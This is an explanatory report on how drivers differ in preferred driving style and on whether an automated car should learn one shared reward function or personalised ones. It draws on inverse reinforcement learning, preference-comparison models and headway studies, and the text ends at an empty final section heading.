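# How drivers differ in preferred driving style, and whether a car should learn one reward or many

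## Driving style and the rewards learned from it

Driving style is how fast a driver usually goes, how closely they follow other cars, and how they brake, turn and overtake. An automated car needs a style too, because traffic law and the need to avoid collisions leave most of these choices open. It can learn one from recordings of how people drive or from their judgements of how a car drives. Engineers then have to decide whether the car should learn one objective for everybody or different objectives for different people.

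Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway, 75 metres behind a lorry doing 25 m/s. Another car is approaching in the passing lane, also at 30 m/s. Over the next ten seconds, the driver could slow gently from the start and settle 50 metres behind the lorry, or hold 30 m/s for eight seconds, then brake firmly and end up 30 metres behind it. The driver could also pull out to pass, which would leave the other car following 30 metres behind. A competent driver can complete any of these trajectories (the car's path and speed over time) without a collision, but people rank them differently because one person resents the lost time and another dislikes following a lorry closely. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out that there are many ways to drive safely through the same situation, and that the choice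 among them depends on each driver's trade-offs.

### Style, skill and headway

Psychologists distinguish driving style from skill. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition from a literature review by Sagberg and colleagues, in which style is "a habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a person or group. Skill is how well someone perceives, decides and handles the controls. A driver needs skill to brake late behind a lorry and stop closing the gap at exactly 30 metres, but habitually braking late behind lorries is a matter of style. This definition excludes panic reactions in emergencies because they are not routine.

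Many authors add that a driving style must be a conscious preference. Sagberg and colleagues drop that condition. This matters for a car that learns from recordings, because it learns a person's habits, and the person may not want all of those habits in a car that drives them.

Driving style is usually placed on a scale from aggressive, with small gaps and high speeds, to defensive, with large gaps and early braking. Basu and colleagues mention one alternative, the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, a questionnaire that sorts drivers into reckless, anxious, angry and patient. A single scale works only to the extent that habits go together, so that someone who follows closely also brakes hard and overtakes readily. Style can vary from one person to another (between-driver variation) and from drive to drive in the same person (within-driver variation). For an automated car, "style" has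 a slightly different meaning. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* applies it to the patterns of vehicle control that the occupants perceive, whoever or whatever produced them.

Following distance can be compared across speeds using time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. A gap of 45 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s and 3 seconds at 15 m/s. Definitions of the gap vary. Basu and colleagues measure from the middle of one car to the middle of the other, which for two cars 4.5 metres long adds 0.15 seconds at 30 m/s compared with measuring from bumper to bumper.

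### A reward as a weighted sum

A reward function is a formula that scores a trajectory. The planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next, compares candidate trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. The simplest reward function adds up measured features of the trajectory, each multiplied by a number called its feature weight:

R = (w_speed × speed) + (w_acc × acceleration) + (w_jerk × jerk) + (w_risk × risk)

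Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a reward of this kind and defines the risk from the vehicle ahead as e^(−headway). That term is 0.37 at a headway of one second, 0.14 at two and 0.05 at three, so an extra second of headway lowers it most when the gap is small. The reward also includes a matching term for the vehicle behind, a term for the braking that the car forces on others, and a fixed penalty for collisions.

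The table applies the four-term formula to the lorry example. Speed is the average amount by which the car exceeds the lorry's 25 m/s, acceleration and jerk are average magnitudes, and risk combines the headway to the vehicle ahead with the headway of the car behind in the passing lane. The weights are invented, with +1 for speed, −1 each for acceleration and jerk, and three different values for risk.

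| Trajectory | Speed | Acceleration | Jerk | Risk | R if w_risk = −5 | R if w_risk = −15 | R if w_risk = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off early | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.1 | **−1.7** |
| Brake late | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.5 | **0.5** | −2.5 |
| Pull out to pass | 5.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | **2.95** | 0.25 | −3.8 |

The last three columns differ only in the risk weight, and a different manoeuvre scores highest in each (in bold). The planner passes the lorry if the weight is above about −11, brakes late if it is between −11 and −20, and eases off early if it is below −20. It doesn't matter that the scores in the last column are negative, because the planner uses only the differences between them.

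The choice of features matters as much as the weights. Easing off early and braking late both lose 5 m/s in ten seconds, so they have the same average acceleration, 0.5 m/s². If speed and acceleration were the only features, braking late would score higher for anyone who values speed at all, and no choice of weights could express the opposite taste. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven driving features, including distance from the lane centre, distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane, but neither acceleration nor jerk, so no weight directly represents a dislike of hard braking. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn that hand-picked features can miss what a user cares about, and they train a neural network to supply additional ones. People can also differ in the targets and limits that define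 a feature. In *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort, but the preferred speed and the limit on time to collision also change with the style a rider asks for.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Hardly anyone could state their own risk weight, so engineers infer it from demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving, used as evidence of what they value. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers infer a reward function under which the observed driving would be a good choice.

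Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives every trajectory a reward of zero. In the lorry example, a driver who eases off early might have a risk weight of −21 or −200. Real drivers are also inconsistent. One who usually eases off early will sometimes brake late, and no single weight explains both choices if we assume that people always pick the best option.

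Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both difficulties by making the driver's choice a matter of probability. They require the model to reproduce the average features of the demonstrated driving and, among all the probability distributions that do so, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences of its own. The result is a simple rule. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

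P(trajectory) = e^R(trajectory) / (sum of e^R over all the candidate trajectories)

Based on the scores in the table, a driver with a risk weight of −30 eases off early with a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a weight of −15 and 10 per cent for −5. One recording of a driver easing off is therefore weak evidence for a strongly negative weight. Three such recordings in the same situation are more than twelve times as probable under −30 as under −15.

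A learning program starts from a guess at the weights, compares the features of the recorded driving with the average features the current model predicts, and adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. Suppose the guess for the risk weight is −15, and the model predicts an average risk of 0.20. If the recorded driving shows a risk of 0.12, the program makes the risk weight more negative. Huang and colleagues also penalise large weights, which keeps the risk weight from growing without limit when a driver eases off every time.

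The sum in the formula runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken, but nobody can list them all on a real road. Huang and colleagues instead use at most 33 candidates for the next five seconds. They vary the final speed by up to 5 m/s either way in steps of 1 m/s, and combine each speed with keeping the lane or moving one lane left or right. They also assume that a driver's weights stay constant, reasoning that motorway driving is fairly settled, so their model ignores variation in a single driver's preferences.

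The list of candidates is a weak point. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that the options in a demonstration are implicit, so the engineer may get them wrong. If the driver behind the lorry never noticed that the passing lane had room, staying there is not evidence that they prefer large gaps.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a person states which of two trajectories they prefer. The engineer chooses the two options and therefore knows them, and the person need not be able to drive either one. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, each question shows a user two simulated drives through the same traffic. Each drive is optimal under a different plausible reward function, so the user is in effect comparing two reward functions. The paper builds a pool of 7,000 questions from 19 such functions and 40 traffic situations.

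The standard way to turn the answers into weights is the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it first in terms of strengths: if options A and B have strengths p_A and p_B, a judge prefers A with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives the form that reward learning uses:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

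The chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference in reward between them. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance. For a person with a risk weight of −30, easing off early has a reward 0.8 higher than braking late, so the chance that they prefer it is 69 per cent. For a person with a weight of −15, the chance is 40 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to pairs of short video clips and compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The paper also assumes that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

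The formula is the rule for demonstrations with only two candidates. Jeon and colleagues build on this by treating both kinds of evidence as approximately rational choices from different sets of options. They multiply the reward by a coefficient, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at a very high β the person almost never errs. In a linear reward, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so choices alone cannot distinguish someone who cares a great deal from someone who answers consistently. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, similarly note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged, and they cap the overall size of the weights. A sensible comparison between two people therefore uses a ratio, such as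 how much extra speed each wants in return for a smaller gap.

A comparison gives less information than a demonstration, because the answer is only "A" or "B". Well-chosen questions make up for some of this. If only the risk weight is unknown and the person answers without error, the answer to "ease off early or brake late?" shows whether the weight is below −20. If it is not, the answer to "brake late or pass?" shows whether it is above or below −11. Biyik and colleagues automate the choice of questions by searching for those whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. To save time, they generate questions in batches, which several people can answer in parallel if their preferences are similar.

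### One reward or many

Both methods can be fitted to data from one driver or from many. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted a single "collective utility function" to their choice of routes. They said that route recommendations could easily be personalised by watching one user. This report calls their function a shared reward, meaning one reward function learned from many people and used for all of them. A personalised reward is a reward function fitted to a single person, or a policy (a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does) trained on such a function. Huang and colleagues fitted both kinds of reward with the same features, once with common weights for all drivers and once with separate weights for each driver.

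A small number of group rewards, each serving people with similar taste, would fall between these options. To the rider, preset modes such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco", which Wang and colleagues describe as typical of existing systems, resemble group rewards. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a continuous version, in which one system serves everybody and each rider has a single adjustable style value. In a linear reward, changing a value like this would move all the weights together along one line, so it could suit a rider who wants high speed and gentle braking only if the line passed through that combination.

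A shared reward is learned from everyone's data and gives engineers only one behaviour to test, but fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled answers treats disagreement between people as one person's inconsistency. Personalised rewards preserve these differences, but each set of weights has to be learned from far less data.

A developer choosing between one reward and many can start by measuring how much drivers differ, then find out what the same people want as passengers, and then test whether one reward predicts their choices about as well as several do. If it does not, the developer has to work out how a merged reward would handle conflicting preferences. That depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one choice, for example by taking a mean, a median or a vote. Where personal rewards look worthwhile, they need enough data from each rider and a safety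 floor, which is a limit, such as a minimum headway, that no personal preference may override. Somebody also needs the authority to set that floor and to choose between one reward and many, and the car's owner, its manufacturer and people in nearby cars may not agree on who that should be.

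## Measuring how much drivers differ

Suppose recordings show one driver averaging one second behind the car ahead and another averaging two. The second driver may prefer larger gaps, or they may have met heavier traffic, driven a car with weaker brakes, followed a van that blocked the view, or felt tired. Only a lasting preference justifies fitting a separate reward for that driver. To isolate it, researchers observe the same people several times, in the same vehicle and on matched roads, and check whether the differences between people are larger than the differences between one person's drives.

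### Following gaps on real roads

Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, had six drivers take the same radar-equipped saloon car along the same two routes near Southampton, England. Each driver made up to five trips on separate days, three on a motorway and two on an urban dual carriageway. The researchers excluded data from moments when the car was speeding up or slowing down by more than 0.6 m/s², reasoning that a driver who is still correcting the gap has not yet reached the one they want. The drivers' average headways ranged from 0.80 to 1.71 seconds on the motorway and from 1.06 to 2.54 seconds on the slower urban road. At 30 m/s, the motorway range corresponds to gaps of 24 to 51 metres.

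Even with one car and fixed routes, speed and the vehicle ahead still vary. Speed explained 30 per cent of the variance in headway. Adding the driver's identity raised this to 43 per cent, and allowing the effect of speed to differ between drivers raised it to 49. Adding the type of vehicle ahead brought the total to 51 per cent, and the type of road added nothing. Headway was roughly constant above 15 m/s and longer at lower speeds. On average, the six drivers followed trucks and vans 0.03 to 0.39 seconds more closely than they followed cars.

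Five of the drivers drove the urban route twice, some weeks apart, in nominally identical conditions. After allowing for speed and the vehicle ahead, Brackstone and colleagues found that four of the five kept a longer gap the second time, three by about 0.2 seconds and one by 0.27. None of the variables they recorded explains the shift. The shift is direct evidence that the same driver's gap varies between drives, but it is small compared with the 1.5-second range between the six drivers on that road.

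Six people are too few to show how much drivers in a population differ. *Heterogeneity of Driving Behaviors in Different Car-Following Conditions* uses data from 100 drivers and finds that differences between drivers are a larger source of variation than changes in one driver over time or the error from ignoring the type of vehicle ahead.

### Preferred and adopted headway

A recording shows the gap a driver kept, which may not be the gap they wanted. In *Preferred or Adopted Time Headway?*, Gouy, Diels and colleagues distinguish preferred headway, the range of headways at which a driver feels safe and comfortable, from adopted headway, the one the driver keeps in a given situation. Adopted headway also depends on visibility, traffic flow and what other drivers do. The researchers had people follow a car through three traffic conditions in a simulator and measured their preferred headway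 separately after each one. The results supported treating the two as distinct.

Researchers have measured preferred headway with the method of limits, a technique from perception research in which a stimulus grows or shrinks step by step until a person reports a change. *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following* (Siebert, Oehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in detail. Its 38 participants, with an average age of 24, sat in a simulator that controlled the gap for them. In one sequence, the gap started at 4 seconds and shrank by half a second every 20 seconds until the participant said "now". In another, it started at half a second and grew. The simulator then repeated the range around each answer in steps of a tenth of a second. The threshold is the average of the answers from both sequences, because people tended to report the change at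 a larger gap when the gap was shrinking.

One group reported when the gap became comfortable or uncomfortable, and the other when it started or stopped feeling risky. Average thresholds ranged from 1.65 to 1.93 seconds, with standard deviations across people of 0.55 to 0.73 seconds. Thresholds did not differ significantly between 50, 100 and 150 km/h, and a person's threshold at one speed predicted their threshold at another, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. The lack of a significant speed effect is compatible with the longer headways that Brackstone and colleagues saw in slow traffic, since those appeared below 54 km/h and the slowest simulator speed was 50 km/h.

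If this stability holds on the road, a car could measure a person's preferred headway at one speed and use it at others. But the experiment was simpler than a real journey, because the car ahead never changed speed within a sequence and each person took part in a single session. The absolute values may not transfer to the road either, since people tend to keep longer headways in simulators, as Siebert and colleagues note.

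Researchers can also tell people what kind of gap to keep. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), 98 drivers from the Washington, DC, area followed a simulated car twice, first at a comfortable distance and then as closely as they might ever follow, for example when in a hurry. At 105 km/h, the middle half of the drivers kept gaps of between 1.54 and 3.09 seconds on the comfortable drive, and between 0.59 and 1.18 seconds on the close one. The median fell from 2.15 to 0.80 seconds, a drop almost as large as the spread of the middle half on the comfortable drive. A recording of someone who is late for work could therefore easily be mistaken for a recording of a different kind of driver.

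### Splitting the variance

A study that is meant to separate people from circumstances needs several drives per person, on different days, over the same route and in the same car. From each drive, the researcher keeps only comparable moments, such as steady following behind a car at 25 to 30 m/s, and reduces them to one number, such as the average headway. Each of these numbers has three parts:

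headway on a drive = population average + the driver's usual difference from it + that drive's difference from the driver's usual headway

If the last two parts are independent, their variances add up to the total. The between-driver share is the fraction of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. When the researcher averages n drives per person, it is

share = B / (B + W/n)

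where B is the between-driver variance and W the within-driver variance.

In an invented example, the between-driver standard deviation is 0.4 seconds and the within-driver standard deviation is 0.3 seconds, so B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. For a single drive the share is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, so more than a third of the variance in a one-drive comparison is unrelated to lasting style. Averaging five drives cuts the within-driver part to 0.018 and raises the share to about 0.90, and reaching 0.95 takes eleven drives.

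To estimate W, the researcher calculates the variance of each person's drives around that person's average, then takes the mean of these variances. The variance of the personal averages is larger than B, because each average still contains some drive-to-drive variation. In the example, that variance would be 0.178, and subtracting W/5 gives B = 0.16.

The share also indicates how much to trust one person's figures. Suppose the population's average headway is 1.6 seconds and a new driver averages 2.2 seconds on their first drive. If the variation is roughly normal, the best estimate of that driver's usual headway is 1.6 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 1.98 seconds. If they still average 2.2 seconds after five drives, the estimate rises to 2.14.

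The share can be high even when the differences are small. Standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03 seconds would also give 0.64, but a difference of 0.04 seconds is only 1.2 metres at 30 m/s. A report on driver differences should therefore give the standard deviations in seconds along with the share.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people complete up to four simulator drives each. Differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the variance in the main outcomes.

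Other researchers have concluded the reverse. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites work in which fluctuations in following behaviour come mainly from individual drivers responding inconsistently, and less from differences between drivers. Much of this disagreement could come from the unit of measurement. On the urban route in Southampton, the standard deviation of a driver's headway within one trip was between 0.31 and 2.15 seconds, even after allowing for speed and the vehicle ahead. The averages of two trips by the same driver differed by only about 0.2 seconds. A researcher who analyses headway second by second will therefore find far more within-driver variation than one who analyses trip averages.

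The averages are the better guide for a developer choosing between one reward and many, because momentary fluctuations include late reactions and lapses of attention that an automated car doesn't need to reproduce. Changes in a driver's style between situations matter more. *Consistency Analysis of Drivers' Car-Following Behaviors* (2025) uses 3,262 car-following periods from 51 drivers on urban expressways to challenge the assumption that one set of parameters describes a driver in all traffic conditions. If someone wants short gaps in a queue and long ones on an open road, a single personal reward fits them badly unless its features include the traffic conditions.

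People also differ in how consistent they are. In *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021), drivers took turns in the same vehicle. Most of those with a mild acceleration style varied little, while a few others varied a great deal. A single value of W for everyone does not capture these differences in consistency. A few drives may be enough to estimate a consistent driver's style, but an erratic driver needs many more.

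### Signs of a bad measurement

The clearest warning sign is a study with only one drive per person. In the invented example, single drives have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. They would have the same standard deviation if everybody had an identical style and varied by 0.5 seconds from day to day, and no statistical method can tell these cases apart without repeated drives. Traffic filmed from the air has this weakness. *Heterogeneity In Car-Following Behavior* uses trajectories filmed from a helicopter and finds considerable differences between car drivers, but each person is driving their own car, so some of the differences may come from the cars, and a single pass cannot show whether a person would drive the same way tomorrow.

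Splitting one recording in two only partly solves this problem. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) fitted a car-following model separately to the first and second halves of road trajectories. The parameters were more similar between halves of one trajectory than between different drivers, especially in longer recordings, but this consistency disappeared in short ones. Even in long recordings, the similarity might not come from the driver, because both halves share the same car and stretch of road and were recorded within minutes of each other.

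Repeated drives can also be too close together. The four drives in the study by Chen and colleagues typically fitted into 46 minutes, so a participant's mood on arrival probably lasted through all of them. Suppose that, in the example, 0.04 of the within-driver variance of 0.09 comes from the day and 0.05 from the individual drive. Averaging five drives from one afternoon reduces the second part to 0.01 but leaves the first unchanged, so the true between-driver share is 0.16 / 0.21, or 0.76. A researcher with data from only that afternoon counts the effect of the day as part of the driver and reports a share of 0.20 / 0.21, or 0.95.

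Two drivers with identical habits can appear to differ if they are measured in different traffic, for example if one commutes on a road with many trucks. Chen and colleagues varied the proportion of automated trucks on a simulated motorway. As it rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the share of following time that participants spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. Participants had not changed their gaps behind either trucks or other vehicles. The share fell because they kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout, and the proportion of time they spent following one rose from 8 to 48 per cent.

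Researchers cannot apply a standard correction for trucks, because the Southampton drivers followed trucks and vans more closely than cars, while the simulator participants did the opposite. They have to compare people behind the same type of vehicle. Task order can also distort the comparison. The drivers in the Federal Highway Administration study followed at 88.5 km/h at both the start and the end of the comfortable drive, and their median headway fell from 2.17 seconds to 1.83. If every participant meets the conditions in the same order, a drift like this looks like an effect of the conditions, so Chen and colleagues randomised the order for each person.

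### Speed, braking and lane changes

The same procedure works for other habits that can be measured. Basu and colleagues record how far before a junction a driver starts to brake, and divide that distance by the car's speed at that moment to get a time to stop. They also record the highest speed in a left turn and the headway during a lane change. Measuring several habits shows whether drivers who are cautious in one are also cautious in the others, which would have to be true for a single scale from aggressive to defensive to describe them well.

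In the simulator study by Itkonen and colleagues, a single scale captured most of the differences between drivers in headway, acceleration and jerk. Each of 15 people drove about 30 kilometres behind a car that kept changing between 10, 30, 50 and 80 km/h. Some stayed close and had to match each change sharply, while others hung back and adjusted their speed more smoothly. A person's average headway explained 66 per cent of the differences in average acceleration and 68 per cent of those in jerk. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of measures that capture the most variation. A single combination captured 91 per cent of the differences between people in these three measures.

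Participants in that simulator had few other ways to differ, because they could not steer or overtake and the car ahead set the speed. Itkonen, Lehtonen and Selpi (2020), in *Characterisation of motorway driving style using naturalistic driving data*, studied ordinary driving by 76 people in Sweden, in two similar Volvo models. Each person contributed at least 135 minutes of motorway driving, and the average was more than eight hours. The researchers used only the months in which driver assistance was switched off, and left out any driving with cruise control. They measured preferred speed relative to the limit, and only when no vehicle was ahead, so that slow traffic would not make a fast driver look slow.

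Two dimensions together captured 67 per cent of the variation in ten measures. Headway, acceleration and jerk made up most of the first, and preferred speed and lane changing made up most of the second. The correlation between the two dimensions was only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the correlations between individual habits, with every measure arranged so that a positive number means caution in one goes with caution in the other. The last column converts each correlation into a chance, assuming the measures follow a normal distribution; 50 per cent would mean no connection.

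| Pair of habits | Correlation | Chance that a driver in the more cautious half on one is also in the more cautious half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Long gaps and gentle acceleration and braking | 0.64 | 72% |
| Long gaps and low speed | 0.42 | 64% |
| Low speed and few lane changes | 0.31 | 60% |
| Long gaps and few lane changes | 0.21 | 57% |
| Low speed and gentle acceleration and braking | 0.15 | 55% |
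| Gentle acceleration and braking and few lane changes | 0.13 | 54% |

Someone who keeps long gaps will therefore probably brake and accelerate gently, but how gently they brake barely predicts how fast they like to go on an empty road. The last three correlations in the table are too weak to distinguish from zero with 76 drivers. A car with one slider from defensive to aggressive would suit many riders on gaps and braking but get their speed wrong. Two settings would do better, one for gaps and smoothness and another for speed and overtaking.

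These figures also have weaknesses. The measure of acceleration covers both speeding up and slowing down, so it cannot identify someone who pulls away gently but brakes late. Lane changing may not be a separate preference, because a driver who wants to go faster meets more vehicles to pass. The link between speed and short gaps could have a similar cause, since fast drivers close up on a slower car just before they overtake it. The participants also drove where and when they liked, and the motorway study by Itkonen and colleagues did not adjust for differences in traffic or weather. It also did not separate the variance within drivers from the variance between them. This report later compares similarity scores within and between drivers to test systems that imitate individual people.

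### Preference or skill

Even a lasting, well-measured difference in headway may reflect skill rather than taste. A driver who brakes late or judges closing speeds badly may have learned to leave more room. *Prefered time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills* tested this on 18 people in a simulator. Those who preferred longer headways made larger steering errors on a winding road and were worse at holding a constant distance from a car whose speed varied between 80 and 100 km/h. They also hardly adjusted their braking to the time left before a collision, whereas people with shorter headways adjusted theirs strongly. Gouy and colleagues summarise related experiments in which drivers with shorter headways braked harder and matched their braking better to the urgency of the situation.

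This matters for an automated car because it does not have the driver's reflexes. Two drivers might each want a margin of 0.8 seconds after they have reacted to the car ahead. If one reacts in 1.2 seconds and the other in 0.7, they will keep headways of 2.0 and 1.5 seconds. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds would give both of them the margin they want at a headway of 1.0 second. If it copied their recorded headways, it would preserve a half-second difference that neither driver wants. The variance split cannot reveal this mistake, because slow reactions persist from drive to drive just as preferences do.

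If skill explains most of the differences in headway, an engineer should replace headway in the reward function with the time left after the car has reacted. The two drivers in the example would then have the same preference, which would strengthen the case for a shared reward, at least for following gaps. If people keep long gaps because they dislike being close to another vehicle, their preferences will differ however well the car brakes, and the case for personalising the gap remains.

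The evidence for the skill explanation is mixed. After the two following drives in the Federal Highway Administration study, participants drove a car with cooperative adaptive cruise control, which uses radio messages between vehicles to help keep a set gap, in this case either 0.6 or 1.1 seconds. After about 20 minutes, the vehicles ahead braked hard and the driver had to step in. People who preferred longer gaps hit the car in front about as often as those who preferred shorter ones (26 of 36, or 72 per cent, compared with 39 of 57, or 68 per cent), and the two groups reacted equally fast. This is evidence against the idea that people who prefer longer gaps are worse at braking. Crashes did vary with the gap the system kept, from about 80 per cent of people following at 0.6 seconds to 61 per cent of those at 1.1.

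With groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between people who prefer long gaps and those who prefer short ones. It also sorted them by the closest gap they would accept rather than the gap they found comfortable, and taking over from an automated system is a different task from following a car oneself. In the simulator study of jerk and headway, Itkonen and colleagues found little connection between headway and driving experience, and interpreted the differences in headway as a learned preference. But experience is only a rough measure of ability, and 15 participants were too few to establish whether the differences came from ability or preference.

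A more direct test is whether people keep the same preference when they don't control the braking. In the experiment by Siebert and colleagues, people first judged gaps that the simulator controlled and later set the gap themselves with the pedals. The two thresholds correlated at between 0.58 and 0.91. People who left more room when driving also wanted more room when they had no braking to do, which suggests that the difference is partly one of comfort. In the Federal Highway Administration's study, however, drivers who preferred long gaps were no more likely than the rest to hold a foot over the brake when another car merged in front of them, and they did not report a higher workload. The agency concluded that such systems could use a single gap for everyone, or a set of gaps based on the physics of the vehicle. It based that conclusion on emergency performance and workload, whereas Siebert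 and colleagues asked people directly about comfort and risk.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether preferences change once people get used to a car that brakes well. Siebert and colleagues cite evidence that preferred distances change with regular use of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap without radio messages. A developer could measure how well each person brakes, let them ride at several headways, and repeat the rides after some weeks. If the people with the weakest braking come to accept shorter gaps, their long headways were largely an adaptation to their own driving. If they still want long gaps, the car should treat that as a preference. However, what people want as passengers can also differ from how they drive for reasons other than skill.

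## Finding out how people want to be driven

People may want to be driven differently from how they drive. A passenger cannot brake, does not know what the car is about to do and may not be watching the road. Some recorded driving also reflects habit, haste or limited skill rather than preference. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, cite an experiment in which older people preferred a car that tended to drive faster than they did, because age had affected their own driving. A car that copied their recordings would be too slow for them. Other people drive faster than they would like to be driven. Researchers therefore put people in a self-driving car and ask what they think of the ride.

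### A disguised copy of one's own driving

Basu and colleagues tested whether people want a car that drives as they do. They recruited 15 students, twelve of them aged 18 to 24, and had each one drive a simulated route of about 15 kilometres, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. At a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulator performed four driving tasks, each in four styles. One style was the participant's own, recorded earlier, and another was a different participant's. The researchers recorded the other two, one aggressive and one defensive, by driving the route themselves or having someone else drive it.

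Participants did not know that one of the four driving styles was their own. In pilot tests, some people had recognised their driving from the jitter caused by the simulator's sensitive controls, so the researchers adjusted the steering and brakes and smoothed the sideways movement in the recordings. They also changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, and presented the styles in random order. After the rides for each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers separately gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging features such as headway and speed in a turn.

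On average, people preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style from their own in at least one task. But the size and direction of the difference depended on the task, and the difference was significant in only two of the four. In one, the car had to change lanes in front of a fast-approaching vehicle and then merge back into steady traffic. In the other, it turned left at a junction.

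In the simplest lane-change task, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving, probably because of the styles on offer. The researchers normalised the scores across participants, so the average participant should be close to zero. The aggressive car scored −0.77 and the defensive car −0.22, so both were more aggressive than the average participant. Someone who wanted extra room could find it in only one of the two recordings. In the left-turn task, the two cars scored −1.82 and 0.77, so people could choose a style more aggressive or more defensive than the average participant's.

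Participants mostly believed that they were choosing their own style. In each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the ride they had rated most like their own driving, and the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs. However, between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify the real recording of their driving, and perceived style correlated with actual style at only 0.40. One participant complained that a recording of their own driving left more room than they would have left. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

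These correlations have other possible explanations. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so someone who enjoyed a ride may have been inclined to rate it as similar to their own driving. Each recording also came from a single session, so a person who drove unusually fast that day would be right to say that the recording was not like them. And the correlations treat about 60 answers, four from each of 15 people, as if they were independent.

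A developer who learns from recordings needs to know how strongly people's actual driving style correlates with the style they prefer. Taken at face value, the experiment's correlations of 0.86 and 0.40 mean that this correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the experiment does not show that recordings are useless for ranking people. The gap thresholds that Siebert and colleagues measured suggest that a recording can rank people roughly correctly by the size of gap they want. It can still be wrong about the size each person wants.

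The study used a small sample of students and a simulator that did not move, which limits how far the average result applies to other people and real cars. It also offered only four styles, so the researchers could identify the best of those four but not the style each person would have chosen freely.

### Rides built around each person

If everyone wanted a slightly gentler version of their own driving, a developer could record people and apply the same correction to all of them. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea with a system that creates more aggressive and more cautious versions of each person's style.

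They first trained a neural network on drives by 30 people. The network represents each driver with three numbers and uses them to predict the driver's following distance, speed and lane changes. It also learns to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which runs from 11 to 55. The researchers can then adjust the three numbers to raise or lower the predicted score. An adjustment equivalent to 15 points makes the car more aggressive or more cautious than the person it is based on. Average speed increased with the predicted score, but the minimum gap and the share of time in the left lane did not change significantly. Aggressiveness in this system therefore mostly means speed, lane changes and how closely the car cuts in.

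Another 24 people then drove on a two-lane motorway with light traffic, in a simulator that reproduces a car's motion. They also rode with a copy of their own style and with altered versions of it. More than 20 per cent (at least five people) preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25 per cent (at least seven) preferred the cautious one. The copies were about 94 per cent accurate for speed and 80 per cent for headway, so some participants may have disliked errors in the copy rather than their own style.

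People who reported driving fast tended to rate the aggressive version more favourably relative to the copy, with absolute correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 for trust, competence and intelligence. Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with so many traits and ratings compared, a few correlations could arise by chance, so a developer should not use a personality test to set someone's driving style. It is harder to dismiss the finding that people disagree about whether the car should be more aggressive or more cautious than they are. Making every car more cautious than its user would worsen the ride for anyone who wants a more aggressive car than a copy of themselves.

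### Steering and self-knowledge

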